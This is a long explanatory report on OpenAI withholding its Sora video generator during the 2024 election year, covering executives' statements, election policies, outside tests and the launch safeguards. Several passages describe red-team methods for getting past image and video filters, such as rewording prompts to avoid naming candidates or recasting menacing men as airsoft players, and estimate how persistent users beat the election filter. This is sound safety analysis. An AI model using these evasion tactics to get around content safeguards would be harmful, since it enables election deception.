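# OpenAI's caution over releasing Sora in the 2024 election year

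## What OpenAI said about Sora and elections in 2024

Sora is an AI model that makes realistic video from a written description. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed it on 15 February 2024 but kept it from the public until it went on sale on 9 December, 34 days after the US presidential election. In the meantime, the company's leaders spoke several times about the danger that convincing fake video could mislead voters, and parts of the press presented that danger as the reason for the delay. The leaders themselves linked the delay to elections less firmly, and they also talked about cost and unfinished engineering.

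### The preview and its promised safeguards

According to *Sora*, OpenAI's page announcing the model, clips could last up to a minute and include several characters and changes of shot. Sora works by diffusion. It starts with something like television static and removes the noise over many steps to produce a scene that fits the prompt. It treats video as small pieces called patches, much as a language model treats text as fragments of words. It also works on many frames at a time, so that a person who passes behind an obstacle looks the same afterward. The clips had no sound and contained errors, and OpenAI gave the example of a cookie that shows no bite mark after someone has bitten it. Even so, Hetzner (2024), in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern ahead of OpenAI's Sora*, judged that an untrained eye could barely tell them from real footage, whereas some AI videos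 from a year earlier had looked amateurish at a glance.

OpenAI gave access that day to outside safety testers and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers, whose advice it wanted on making the tool useful to professionals. Everyone else could only watch the samples.

The Independent reported that people on social media were worried about Sora being released in a US election year. It cited Rachel Tobac, an ethical hacker who advised the US government's cybersecurity agency and feared that people would use videos like Sora's to trick and manipulate the public. Americans would elect a president, the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate on 5 November. The European Union and India were also holding elections, Britain expected a general election, and Hetzner wrote that over half of the world's population had elections in 2024.

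OpenAI responded to these worries with a list of safeguards. The first was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output so that its makers can fix the weaknesses they find. A red teamer might request a news-style clip of a polling station on fire and, if the model refused, reword the request until it produced the clip or the tester gave up. For Sora, OpenAI said it was working with experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias.

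Two further measures concerned provenance, meaning where a piece of media came from and how it was made. OpenAI was building a detection classifier, a model that judges whether Sora generated a video. It also planned to attach C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) metadata, an industry-standard, cryptographically signed record of origin stored with the file. This metadata gives a clear answer while it stays attached, but it is lost if someone screen-records the video. The classifier doesn't depend on metadata, so it can examine any video, though its estimate may be wrong.

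Finally, OpenAI planned to use filters, most of which it had already built for its image generator, DALL·E 3. One classifier would check each prompt and reject requests for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery, celebrity likenesses or other people's intellectual property. Others would screen the frames of every video before the user saw it.

Much of this was still planned. Testing had begun, but the prompt filter would apply "once in an OpenAI product", and the company promised the metadata only "if we deploy the model". The page mentions misinformation but not elections. That omission mattered in practice, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson showed within days in a piece that Gulf News printed as *Sora*. She imagined an adversary generating footage of enormous queues outside polling places in bad weather to persuade people that voting is not worth the trouble. Such a clip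 would contain no celebrities, violence or hateful imagery, so a filter would have to detect the intent behind it, which the prompt might not reveal.

Olson also calculated that if OpenAI tested Sora for about six months, as it had GPT-4, its leading language model, it would release Sora in August, some three months before the US vote. Olson urged the company to consider waiting until the vote was over. In a passage that Slashdot excerpted, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Olson that testing had no set length: "We will take our time to assess critical areas for harms ..." The suggestion to wait was in print from the first week, and OpenAI had neither accepted nor rejected it.

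### From "not any time soon" to "definitely this year"

Before the end of February, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had no release schedule for Sora. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack while it generates*, OpenAI gave two reasons: it did not want to take safety risks in a year with so many elections, and the model was not technically ready. The second reason was plausible, since in one of the two clips OpenAI made at Bloomberg's request, a parrot had become a monkey by the end.

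The leaders of the Sora team then spoke to the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. The interview probably dates from early March, when, according to a later chronology in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo as the company courts Hollywood*, OpenAI said it had no release schedule. Woshipm, a Chinese site, published a bilingual transcript, *Sora 团队专访*. Tim Brooks, a research lead, said the team had no "current timelines" for turning Sora into a product and had shown it early to collect feedback, including on what safety work it needed. When Brownlee asked whether the public would get it soon, Aditya Ramesh, another lead, replied, "Not any time soon, I think."

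Ramesh talked about misinformation, but nobody in the conversation mentioned an election. He said that as generated video approached the point where nobody could tell it from real video, OpenAI wanted to be careful about releasing it, so that people on social media would know when a clip could be fake. He described the planned classifier as a first step and not a complete solution.

The outlook changed within days. On 13 March the Wall Street Journal published Stern (2024), *OpenAI Made Me Crazy Videos*, columnist Joanna Stern's interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Shivam (2024), in *Sora*, reported the next day that Murati had said the model would come out "definitely this year", and perhaps in "a few months". Murati called Sora a research output that was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E, and said OpenAI was working to bring the price down to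 a similar level.

Stern then asked, in Hetzner's paraphrase, whether Murati felt comfortable releasing Sora before the US election in November. Murati answered that this was "certainly a consideration" in dealing with misinformation and harmful bias. She said OpenAI would "not be releasing anything that we don't feel confident on" in terms of how it might affect "global elections". She expected a policy like DALL·E's, which bars depictions of public figures, and said the company was still discovering the model's limits.

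A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the obstacles in a different order. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him why he was concerned about releasing Sora and what the dangers were. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he first said that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do to make Sora efficient enough to serve everyone who would want it. He then mentioned deepfakes (realistic synthetic media that falsely depict a person or event) and misinformation. Altman's choice to start with efficiency when asked about danger suggests that OpenAI would not have released Sora that spring even without an election.

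### Altman at Brookings

By May, OpenAI was counting the fact that it had not released Sora among its election precautions. *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (OpenAI, 2024), a slide deck hosted by the California Senate, includes the line "Sora has not been publicly released" on a page headed "Safety by design", alongside red teaming and the company's published principles for model behaviour. Of OpenAI's own documents, this one ties the delay to elections most directly, but it makes no commitment about how long Sora would remain unreleased.

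Altman was asked about Sora on 7 May at an online event held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research body. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, asked how OpenAI was thinking about the release of Sora and Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, given the worries about trustworthy information. According to the Brookings transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), Altman replied by describing the company's general approach, iterative deployment. OpenAI previews a technology, brings in external testers, and releases it to a few thousand users, then perhaps to a few million, and then more widely, with "gates along the way" at which it studies what has happened. The reasoning is that a developer cannot foresee every use in private, and that society needs time to adjust.

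Altman said that a company should not release too early, but also not too late, especially when competitors might go first with less care. He did not say whether Sora would be released before or after the US election.

Altman used the word "paranoid" a few minutes later, when Wirtschafter asked about the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive AI, which leading technology companies had signed at the Munich Security Conference that year. He said that the companies were trying to measure what was happening and to prevent interference, and that "we're going to be, like, paranoid about it until the elections are done". He added that there would be more elections after that. He was promising general vigilance about AI and elections, and it would be a stretch to read this as a launch plan for Sora. Altman remarked that the predicted flood of misinformation had not yet arrived, and he was more concerned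 about AI that persuades people one at a time, in conversation, than about fake footage. He said he worried most about the speed and size of the social and economic change that AI may bring.

Murati spoke once more before the election campaign reached its height, in On With Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), an interview released on 5 July. She no longer said Sora would be released "definitely this year". "We don't have a timeline for public release," she said. She explained that OpenAI had to work out the guardrails because video was more emotionally powerful than text, and that it also had to settle what the product would look like and what business model would support it. When Swisher raised the presidential election, Murati said OpenAI was working to prevent abuse, reduce political bias in its models, and point people to correct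 voting information, but she did not say it was holding Sora back.

### What Murati committed to

In March, Murati made Sora's release conditional on OpenAI's own confidence. She did not specify a test Sora would have to pass, a level of risk that would be too high, an outsider who would check OpenAI's judgement, or a release date. About four fifths of the time left in 2024 when the interview appeared fell before the election on 5 November, and "a few months" suggested a summer release. OpenAI could have released Sora in August, declared itself confident in the safeguards, and still kept to everything she had said.

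The phrase "global elections" makes the condition broader and vaguer than a pledge about the US vote. Read strictly, it covered the Indian and European Parliament elections in the spring as well as the American election in the autumn. It also did not lapse when the American polls closed, since some country is always about to vote, so a launch in December had to meet the same standard as one in October. A month earlier, Olson had proposed a simpler commitment, to wait until Americans had voted. Murati could have made that commitment when she answered Stern's question, but she did not.

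The stronger reading has some merit. When asked about November, Murati talked about what OpenAI would not release, and a listener could fairly infer that the company was reluctant to launch Sora in the last weeks of a campaign. Her remark also meant that if OpenAI had released Sora in September, it would have had to tell reporters what had made it confident.

Some press accounts overstated what Murati had said. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora will one day add audio, editing, and may allow nudity* reported that the team would not feel comfortable releasing something that "might affect global elections". This omits the test of confidence and comes close to describing a ban, because any tool for making realistic video might affect an election. Benzinga's *OpenAI's Mira Murati Lists Out The Real 'Issues' Delaying Sora AI Release* called misinformation the "actual reason" for the delay. That claim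 is better supported, since the report quotes Murati calling misinformation "the reason why we're not actually deploying the systems yet". But the quotation contains an ellipsis, and it follows her remarks on watermarks and on how people can trust that footage is real. She was describing an unsolved technical problem that had no particular connection with the November election.

Bloomberg's February report also became more definite as others repeated it. The Decoder's first summary referred to the number of elections that year, while its later chronology referred to the US elections in particular. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati doesn't know what data Sora was trained on* gave a more careful account of the March interview, saying only that the November vote "may affect" the schedule.

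The firmer versions also leave out cost, although Murati and Altman both treated it as something OpenAI had to solve before release. Either cost or concern about the election could have led OpenAI to wait, so the delay alone cannot show which mattered more. Murati had left OpenAI by the time Sora came out, having announced her departure on 25 September 2024. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, explained the delay in October.

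## OpenAI's election rules for 2024 and what happened under them

OpenAI published its rules for the 2024 elections on 15 January, a month before it showed Sora. They applied to products that people could already use, mainly ChatGPT and DALL·E 3. OpenAI updated the page in May, October and November, but no version mentions Sora.

### The rules of 15 January

OpenAI barred developers from using its technology to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It said the ban would last until it knew more about how effective its tools might be at persuasion tailored to individuals. It also prohibited chatbots that impersonated candidates or institutions such as a local government, and applications that discouraged voting, whether by misstating who could vote and where or by claiming that a vote is meaningless.

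These were terms of use, which work only if OpenAI notices a breach and acts on it. It built other measures into its products. DALL·E declined requests for images of real people, including candidates, and the images it made carried C2PA metadata. When Americans asked ChatGPT where to vote, it directed them to CanIVote.org, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State. In May OpenAI added a similar referral for the European Parliament elections.

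The campaigning ban failed its first outside test on the day OpenAI published the post. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with Mozilla (2024), used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to write personalised ads for the US campaign. It took about five minutes and no special prompting, although OpenAI's usage policy expressly prohibited campaign material aimed at particular demographics. One informal trial doesn't show how often ChatGPT complied with such requests, or whether a moderator might have caught the account later.

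### The Munich accord and the letter to Senator Warner

On 16 February, the day after the Sora preview, technology companies announced a joint pledge in Munich. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) named eight of them, including OpenAI, and reported that twelve more were signing. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted that the industry was also pushing ahead with more advanced technology, citing OpenAI's new video tool.

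The pledge, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), is voluntary and contains eight commitments on matters such as provenance, detection and public education. It covers convincing AI-generated media that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. Parmy Olson's imagined clip of polling-place queues fits this definition poorly because it would not show an identifiable person or misstate a voting rule.

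The accord also excludes "models or demos intended for research purposes". OpenAI promised to assess the election risks of the models the accord covers, but that promise did not clearly apply to Sora while it remained a research preview. None of the eight commitments restricts when a company may release a new model.

On 14 May OpenAI endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would ban distributing deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions to protect free speech. As OpenAI described it, the ban applied to distribution, so it would not have stopped a developer from releasing a video generator. The bill had still not become law in May 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported that OpenAI was endorsing it again.

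Also on 14 May, Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the accord's signatories to ask how they were carrying it out. Warner (2024) asked Adobe, Alphabet and others the same nine questions, covering metadata, voter education, detection tools and help for victims of impersonation. He did not ask when the companies would release new models or what they would require before releasing one.

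Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 29 May with a four-page letter. She discussed Sora in only one sentence, writing that OpenAI would add C2PA metadata to it (Makanju, 2024). She did not mention that the company was keeping Sora from the public, set out conditions for its release, or connect it with any election, but she said that Voice Engine, the voice-cloning tool, was in "a limited research preview".

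The omission may not have been evasive, since Warner had not asked about release dates. But Makanju wrote the letter eleven weeks after the Wall Street Journal published Murati's remarks, and in the same month as the slide deck that listed withholding Sora as a precaution. If OpenAI had decided to hold Sora until after the election, the letter would have been an obvious place to say so.

Senator Mark Warner published the companies' replies in August. In his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), he criticized the companies as a group, without singling out OpenAI, for "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. In September, OpenAI gave a little more detail in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, describing Sora and Voice Engine as "non-public models" limited to small research previews.

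OpenAI reported more than most signatories did. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists OpenAI among six companies that answered all three requests for information, from Warner, the accord's website and the Brennan Center. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had to take the companies' accounts at face value. The accord included no independent audit or agreed measure of progress.

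### Sora and Voice Engine

OpenAI handled election risk by restricting what the public could do with ChatGPT and DALL·E and by letting only selected people use Sora and Voice Engine's cloning feature.

Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year" and that the company would not widely release the tool for the time being. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters had already received a robocall in a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice.

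OpenAI was more specific about Voice Engine than about Sora. It required its test partners to get the speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. It also said that any broad release of such technology should include both a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not copy. Outsiders could later look for both features, but Murati had set no condition for Sora that they could check.

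The company withheld only part of Voice Engine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had supplied ChatGPT's voices since September 2023, using recordings of professional actors. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would also limit GPT-4o, a newer model that generates speech directly, to preset voices.

OpenAI released Sora within five weeks of the 2024 election but still restricted voice cloning long after it. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) stated in December 2025 that OpenAI offered custom voices only to eligible customers, to ensure safe use. OpenAI's current documentation keeps that limit for voices copied from a recording and requires the speaker to record a statement of consent. The election calendar therefore cannot have been the main reason for restricting voice cloning.

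### OpenAI's figures and the outside tests

Three days after the US vote, OpenAI reported the results of its election measures. It estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day. In that month, about 1 million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses had encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that influence operations aimed at the US election had gone viral or built a lasting audience by using its models.

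OpenAI did not say how many requests for images of the five politicians had succeeded, so nobody can work out what share it blocked. The number of blocked requests is also not a count of people, since one persistent user could account for dozens, and it includes requests for harmless jokes as well as forged arrest photographs. The referral figure counts the responses ChatGPT gave, and some of the people who received them may never have opened the site. OpenAI disrupted several influence operations during the year and reported that the ones it knew about had not found a large audience, but it could not count any that it missed.

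Outside researchers could measure what got past the safeguards because they chose the requests themselves. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaigning non-profit, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators. Half asked for compromising pictures of Biden or Trump, and half for scenes that could pass as proof of election fraud or voter intimidation. Testers started with a plain request, then reworded it to get around the safeguards, for instance by describing a candidate without naming him. They counted a safeguard failure when the picture matched the request and at least two of three researchers judged it realistic and misleading.

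ChatGPT Plus failed in 28% of its runs, the lowest rate of the four, while Midjourney had the highest at 65%. ChatGPT Plus produced no misleading pictures of the candidates, but it failed in 11 of its 20 runs about voting (55%). It failed only when testers reworded their prompts. One tester got a picture of menacing men approaching a line of voters by describing the men as a group who had just come from an airsoft tournament. The Center quoted OpenAI's content rules as prohibiting images of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, but the safeguards blocked misleading images of politicians much more reliably than the others.

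These percentages are rough because each half had only 20 prompts, and they measure how often a determined tester succeeds, not how often ordinary users do. In June the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had failed in 3.3% of tests involving six American and European leaders, compared with 40% for Midjourney. The follow-up covered only leaders, so it could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness on voting scenes.

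A longer study suggests that refusal counts can also understate a safeguard's effect. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 image prompts. They sent all 400 to three services every week from August to November 2024, or 7,200 requests per service. DALL·E 3, accessed through OpenAI's developer interface, blocked only 17%. But OpenAI also automatically rewrote the prompts it allowed, and just 1% of those still contained a politician's name afterwards. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for a "Caucasian male politician".

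The blocking was also inconsistent. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked a paraphrase only 25% of the time. The 1% figure refers to names in prompts, so it doesn't measure how closely the faces in the pictures resembled real people.

These tests are the closest evidence of how Sora might have behaved if it had been public in 2024, because OpenAI planned to reuse most of DALL·E 3's filters. With those filters alone, Sora would probably have blocked most requests for fake videos of Trump, but a persistent user could often have gotten a fake scene at a polling station.

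### Rival video generators and AI's part in the elections

People could get what OpenAI refused them from other companies. StarryAI, which Greene and colleagues also tested, blocked none of their 7,200 requests, and Stability AI blocked almost none until late October. Value the Markets' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine* reported that start-ups were already selling voice cloning while OpenAI withheld its own.

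The public could also use other video generators. The American company Runway had offered one since 2023. In June 2024 Luma AI opened its Dream Machine to the public, and around the start of July Runway released a much improved model, Gen-3 Alpha, to its customers. Later in July the Chinese company Kuaishou opened Kling to users worldwide. These tools typically made clips of five to ten seconds, far shorter than the minute OpenAI had advertised for Sora, but long enough to show a queue at a polling place. Realistic AI video was therefore available during the last three months of the campaign even though OpenAI held Sora back. At most, the delay kept another powerful generator, from the company with the best-known chatbot, out of general use.

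In *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) found that AI-generated misinformation played a much smaller part in the election than many had feared. Falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly as text or as images and video taken out of context. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Most of the political deepfakes in a database kept by researchers at Purdue University were satire.

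Experts gave PolitiFact different explanations. Daniel Schiff of Purdue thought that deepfake detection, public-awareness campaigns and outright bans had all mattered. PolitiFact counted OpenAI's ban on campaign use and its refusal to depict real people among the safeguards. Paul Barrett of New York University said that people who wanted to mislead voters had not needed generative AI. Both could be right, but only Schiff's explanation implies that companies' restraint made much difference. It rests on expert judgement, because nobody can rerun the campaign without the safeguards.

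PolitiFact's evidence on how well the safeguards worked is also mixed. PolitiFact reported that ChatGPT still wrote campaign messages for specific groups of voters, but it based that claim on a Washington Post test from August 2023, before the January rules. PolitiFact's reporters easily got Meta AI to make pictures that could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

The foreign operations offer some support for Barrett's view. US intelligence agencies found that they used staged videos with actors more often than AI. In one video, which analysts tied to a Russian network, a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. The video's makers filmed a real person, although anyone could use Kling or Gen-3 Alpha by early September, when PolitiFact was already checking the story.

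## Testing before release and the launch after the election

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the model's risks and how the company tested it and added safeguards before release. OpenAI published it on 9 December, the day subscribers got access to Sora. It is the fullest account of what the company did in the ten months after the preview, though OpenAI organised the tests itself and chose which results to publish.

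### Red teaming and early access

In early 2024, red teamers tested a version of Sora without the safeguards OpenAI planned to build into the product. In another round, from September into December, external testers in nine countries used the product itself while OpenAI revised it. They tested more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI credited 20 people by name and the company Scale AI.

The testers covered sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation. They made plain requests and tried to get around the filters. They uploaded images and videos, including some of public figures, and used Sora's editing tools to see whether altering or blending clips would produce prohibited content.

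OpenAI reported several weaknesses in Sora's safeguards. Those against sexual content worked less well in some contexts until the company added more protection. Persistent testers learned which requests the filters would refuse and found others that got through. The upload filters had gaps, and testers could turn a harmless upload into violent, sexual or deepfake material. In response, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, its lists of blocked terms and the thresholds at which its classifiers block a video. It also applied stricter moderation to uploads that included people.

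OpenAI did not publish how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules, or how that share changed between September and December, so the total does not show how safe the product was when testing ended. Misinformation was on the list of subjects, but OpenAI described no findings about elections from the red teaming. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had published failure rates for DALL·E's handling of candidates and voting scenes, but there is no comparable figure for Sora from the red teamers.

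A separate group of more than 300 early users, mainly artists, designers and filmmakers, made more than 500,000 requests from over 60 countries in nine months. Their requests were good evidence of how professionals would use Sora, but few of these users had reason to fake a scene at a polling station. Because artists said that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported on 26 November that some early testers had leaked access to Sora in protest at "corporate AI overlords", and OpenAI paused the programme.

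OpenAI also considered Sora under its Preparedness Framework, which it used to judge whether a new model added serious risks. The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI said it had no evidence of significant risk in the first three, but that Sora might pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into acting against their interests). It listed safeguards but didn't give Sora a risk level for persuasion or state what level would have prevented release. The system card describes work that could support the confidence Mira Murati had required for release, but doesn't specify how much of this work was enough.

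### How the election filter worked

Sora launched with a filter for deceptive election content, which had not been on the list of safeguards OpenAI published in February. The company built the filter by customising one of its GPT language models.

The filter first checks the text of the prompt together with any uploaded image or video, because words that are harmless alone may be deceptive next to a particular picture. Sora takes at least a few seconds to make a video, so the filter can run during that time without making the user wait longer. If it detects an apparent attempt to make deceptive election content, the system blocks the output. The system also checks one frame per second of the finished video and can block the video before the user sees it. For child safety, OpenAI checks two frames per second.

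According to OpenAI, these checks target deceptive election content that shows "fraudulent, unethical or otherwise illegal activity". A fake video of an official destroying ballots clearly qualifies. The polling-place queues in Parmy Olson's Gulf News column fit less well, because they show people standing in the rain, which is neither fraudulent nor illegal. A caption would make such a video deceptive by claiming that it showed a real queue outside a particular polling place that day.

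OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene that a filmmaker could use legitimately but someone else could pass off as news. The company wrote that it was "not practical nor advisable" to prevent every misuse that depends on context. It relied instead on metadata and watermarks to help viewers recognise such clips.

OpenAI tested the election filter on about 500 prompts. It reported that the filter caught 98.23% of the deceptive prompts (recall) and that 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive (precision), so about one flag in nine was a false alarm.

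OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 prompts were deceptive. As an illustration, if half were, the filter would have caught about 246 of the 250 deceptive prompts. Since 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive, it would have flagged about 277 in total, and so wrongly blocked about 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, or about 12%.

The same error rates have very different consequences when deceptive prompts are rare, as they probably would be among ordinary users. The right-hand column below shows the results of those rates for a million prompts, of which 1,000 are deceptive.

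| | 500 prompts, 250 deceptive | 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive prompts blocked | about 246 | about 982 |
| Deceptive prompts missed | about 4 | about 18 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | about 31 | about 124,000 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are deceptive | 89% | under 1% |

Precision falls sharply in the second case because harmless prompts outnumber deceptive ones 999 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The figure of 124,000 depends heavily on the assumed mix of the test set. If only a fifth of the 500 prompts had been deceptive, the published scores would imply an error rate of about 3% on harmless prompts, or about 31,000 wrong blocks per million prompts. The real rate might be lower still if most of the harmless test prompts were about elections, since a filter is less likely to wrongly block an unrelated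 prompt, such as a request for sumo-wrestling bears.

The number of misses depends less on the mix, but the test may still have understated it because the prompts were synthetic. OpenAI said its evaluations as a whole drew on early users' requests, red teamers' examples and prompts written by GPT-4, but it described the election set as based on synthetic data. A language model asked to write deceptive prompts may state the deception more openly than a person trying to get past a filter. The people most likely to try would also adapt, so a high score on single prompts is little evidence of how the filter would handle a determined user. If each attempt had an independent 1.77% chance of getting through, someone who tried 40 different prompts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI said it monitored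 patterns of use and penalised users who broke its rules.

The published scores also appear to cover only the filtering of what users submit. The scan of finished videos might have caught some of the cases the filter missed, but OpenAI gave no combined result for election content. It did give one for nudity and suggestive content, where checks on the output raised the share of violating samples blocked from 97.25% to 97.59%, or roughly one more sample out of about 200.

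### The terms of the launch

OpenAI launched a new version, Sora Turbo. The company's *Sora is here* (2024) described it as significantly faster than the February model and said it could make clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had advertised. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, and the more expensive Pro plan offered ten times as much use. Users had to be at least 18.

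Sora launched wherever ChatGPT was available, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Hersey (2024) reported in *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU* that the company attributed the exclusion of Britain and the EU to additional compliance requirements there. Altman wrote on launch day that the delay was to "comply with regulation", according to AFP's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025). Neither the company nor Altman mentioned elections in these explanations. OpenAI opened Sora to all the excluded countries on 28 February 2025.

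The strictest limits concerned real people. Only a small group of early testers could upload a photograph or video of a person and have Sora animate it, and they could not upload images of minors. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that most users could not make videos of humans, but OpenAI's own documents describe a narrower rule, which applied to uploads. The system card sets out special checks for text prompts that describe children, which would have little purpose if text prompts could not produce people. An ordinary subscriber could therefore ask for a video of invented voters, subject to the election filter.

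Sora used a language model to rewrite users' text prompts. It replaced the names of public figures with descriptions of people, much as DALL·E 3 did. Another filter checked for attempts to show people in harmful or misleading ways. OpenAI published no success rate for either measure, although fake videos of candidates were the election deepfakes that its rules addressed most directly.

Every video carried C2PA metadata, as OpenAI had promised, and had a moving visible watermark by default. At launch, customers who paid for the Pro plan could download videos without the watermark, which was the sign an ordinary viewer would notice. Those downloads still contained the metadata.

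OpenAI also built a search tool to help establish whether a video had come from Sora. At launch, only its own investigators could use it, so a journalist who received a clip without its watermark or metadata could not run the check, although OpenAI said it might work with non-profits and research organisations later. Park (2024), the company's head of policy for the US and Canada, told senators on 20 December that members of the public could report suspected violations through an online form, which OpenAI was working to build into its tools.

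OpenAI did not mention elections in its launch post, where it said its top priority was blocking especially damaging abuse such as child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes. At the launch event, according to Futurism, product lead Rohan Sahai said the company had "a big target on our back" and wanted to prevent illegal activity while leaving room for creative expression.

### Why the release came after the vote

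During a Reddit question session on 31 October, five days before the election, a user asked Kevin Weil whether computing requirements or safety was holding Sora back. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*, Weil replied that OpenAI needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and scale up its computing capacity. He did not rank these reasons or mention the election. Impersonation is a concern during a campaign, but it is also a concern in fraud and sexual deepfakes, which remain a problem after an election.

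A lot of evidence suggests that Sora was too slow and expensive to release widely. According to Hetzner, Murati said in March that Sora was expensive because OpenAI had concentrated first on making it as capable as possible. The February model reportedly needed more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). On the day of Weil's reply, Altman said that OpenAI faced "limitations and hard decisions" about how to divide its computing capacity. The project also lost one of its leaders, Tim Brooks, to Google in October.

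OpenAI temporarily stopped creating Sora accounts at launch because of heavy traffic, the Associated Press reported. Nine days after the release, Gülen (2024) reported in *Sora API won’t happen (for now)* that the company was struggling with demand and had no immediate plan to let developers build Sora into their own software. OpenAI said even the faster version was not yet affordable for everyone, and it still often got the physics of a scene wrong. These problems would probably have been worse in August, whether or not there was an election.

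The best evidence that OpenAI was being cautious about the election comes from earlier in the year: the Bloomberg report that The Decoder relayed in February, Murati's answer in March, and the May slide deck in which OpenAI described not releasing Sora as a precaution. Legislators received those slides for a joint hearing on AI and elections on 4 June, according to a California State Assembly list of hearing documents. OpenAI therefore told lawmakers the delay was a precaution, whatever its actual cause.

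OpenAI later told CNBC that Sora was still in research "due to conversations with policymakers", according to The Decoder, which suggested a possible link to the company's concern about the US election. Those conversations could also have been about copyright or about deepfakes in general.

The timing of the tests is consistent with either explanation, that Sora wasn't ready or that OpenAI delayed it because of the election. External testing of the product began only in September, so a launch before the election on 5 November would have allowed about two months of it at most, compared with six for GPT-4. Red teaming also continued for weeks after the vote. Both facts make it unlikely that the company was holding back a finished product until the election was over. But OpenAI decided when that testing would start, and if its managers had already ruled out an autumn launch because of the election,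 they would have had little reason to begin sooner.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named the election as the reason for the December date. That reason does not appear in the launch post, the system card, Weil's answer or Park's letter. In the launch post, OpenAI said it was releasing Sora "now" to give society time to explore the technology and develop norms and safeguards, an argument that would have applied equally to a September release. In November 2025, CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* stated that OpenAI had delayed Sora until after the elections because of concern about disinformation, but did not attribute the explanation to anyone at the company.

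Cost, capacity and unfinished testing are enough to account for most of the delay, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly mentioned the first two. The election more plausibly gave the company another reason not to hurry, especially in the last weeks of the campaign. OpenAI did not say that it was waiting for the election, but a company might avoid saying so because that would invite questions about why the product was safe enough a month later. Showing that the election played a larger role would require evidence from inside OpenAI that the company held back a version that was otherwise ready to release before 5 November.

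## Sora 2 and the 2026 midterms

OpenAI released its second video model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, thirteen months before the US midterms. But in March 2024 Mira Murati had spoken of "global elections", and some of those were closer. Moldova had just voted, and New York would elect a mayor five weeks later. OpenAI didn't mention elections in its launch post or the model's system card.

### The release and its safeguards

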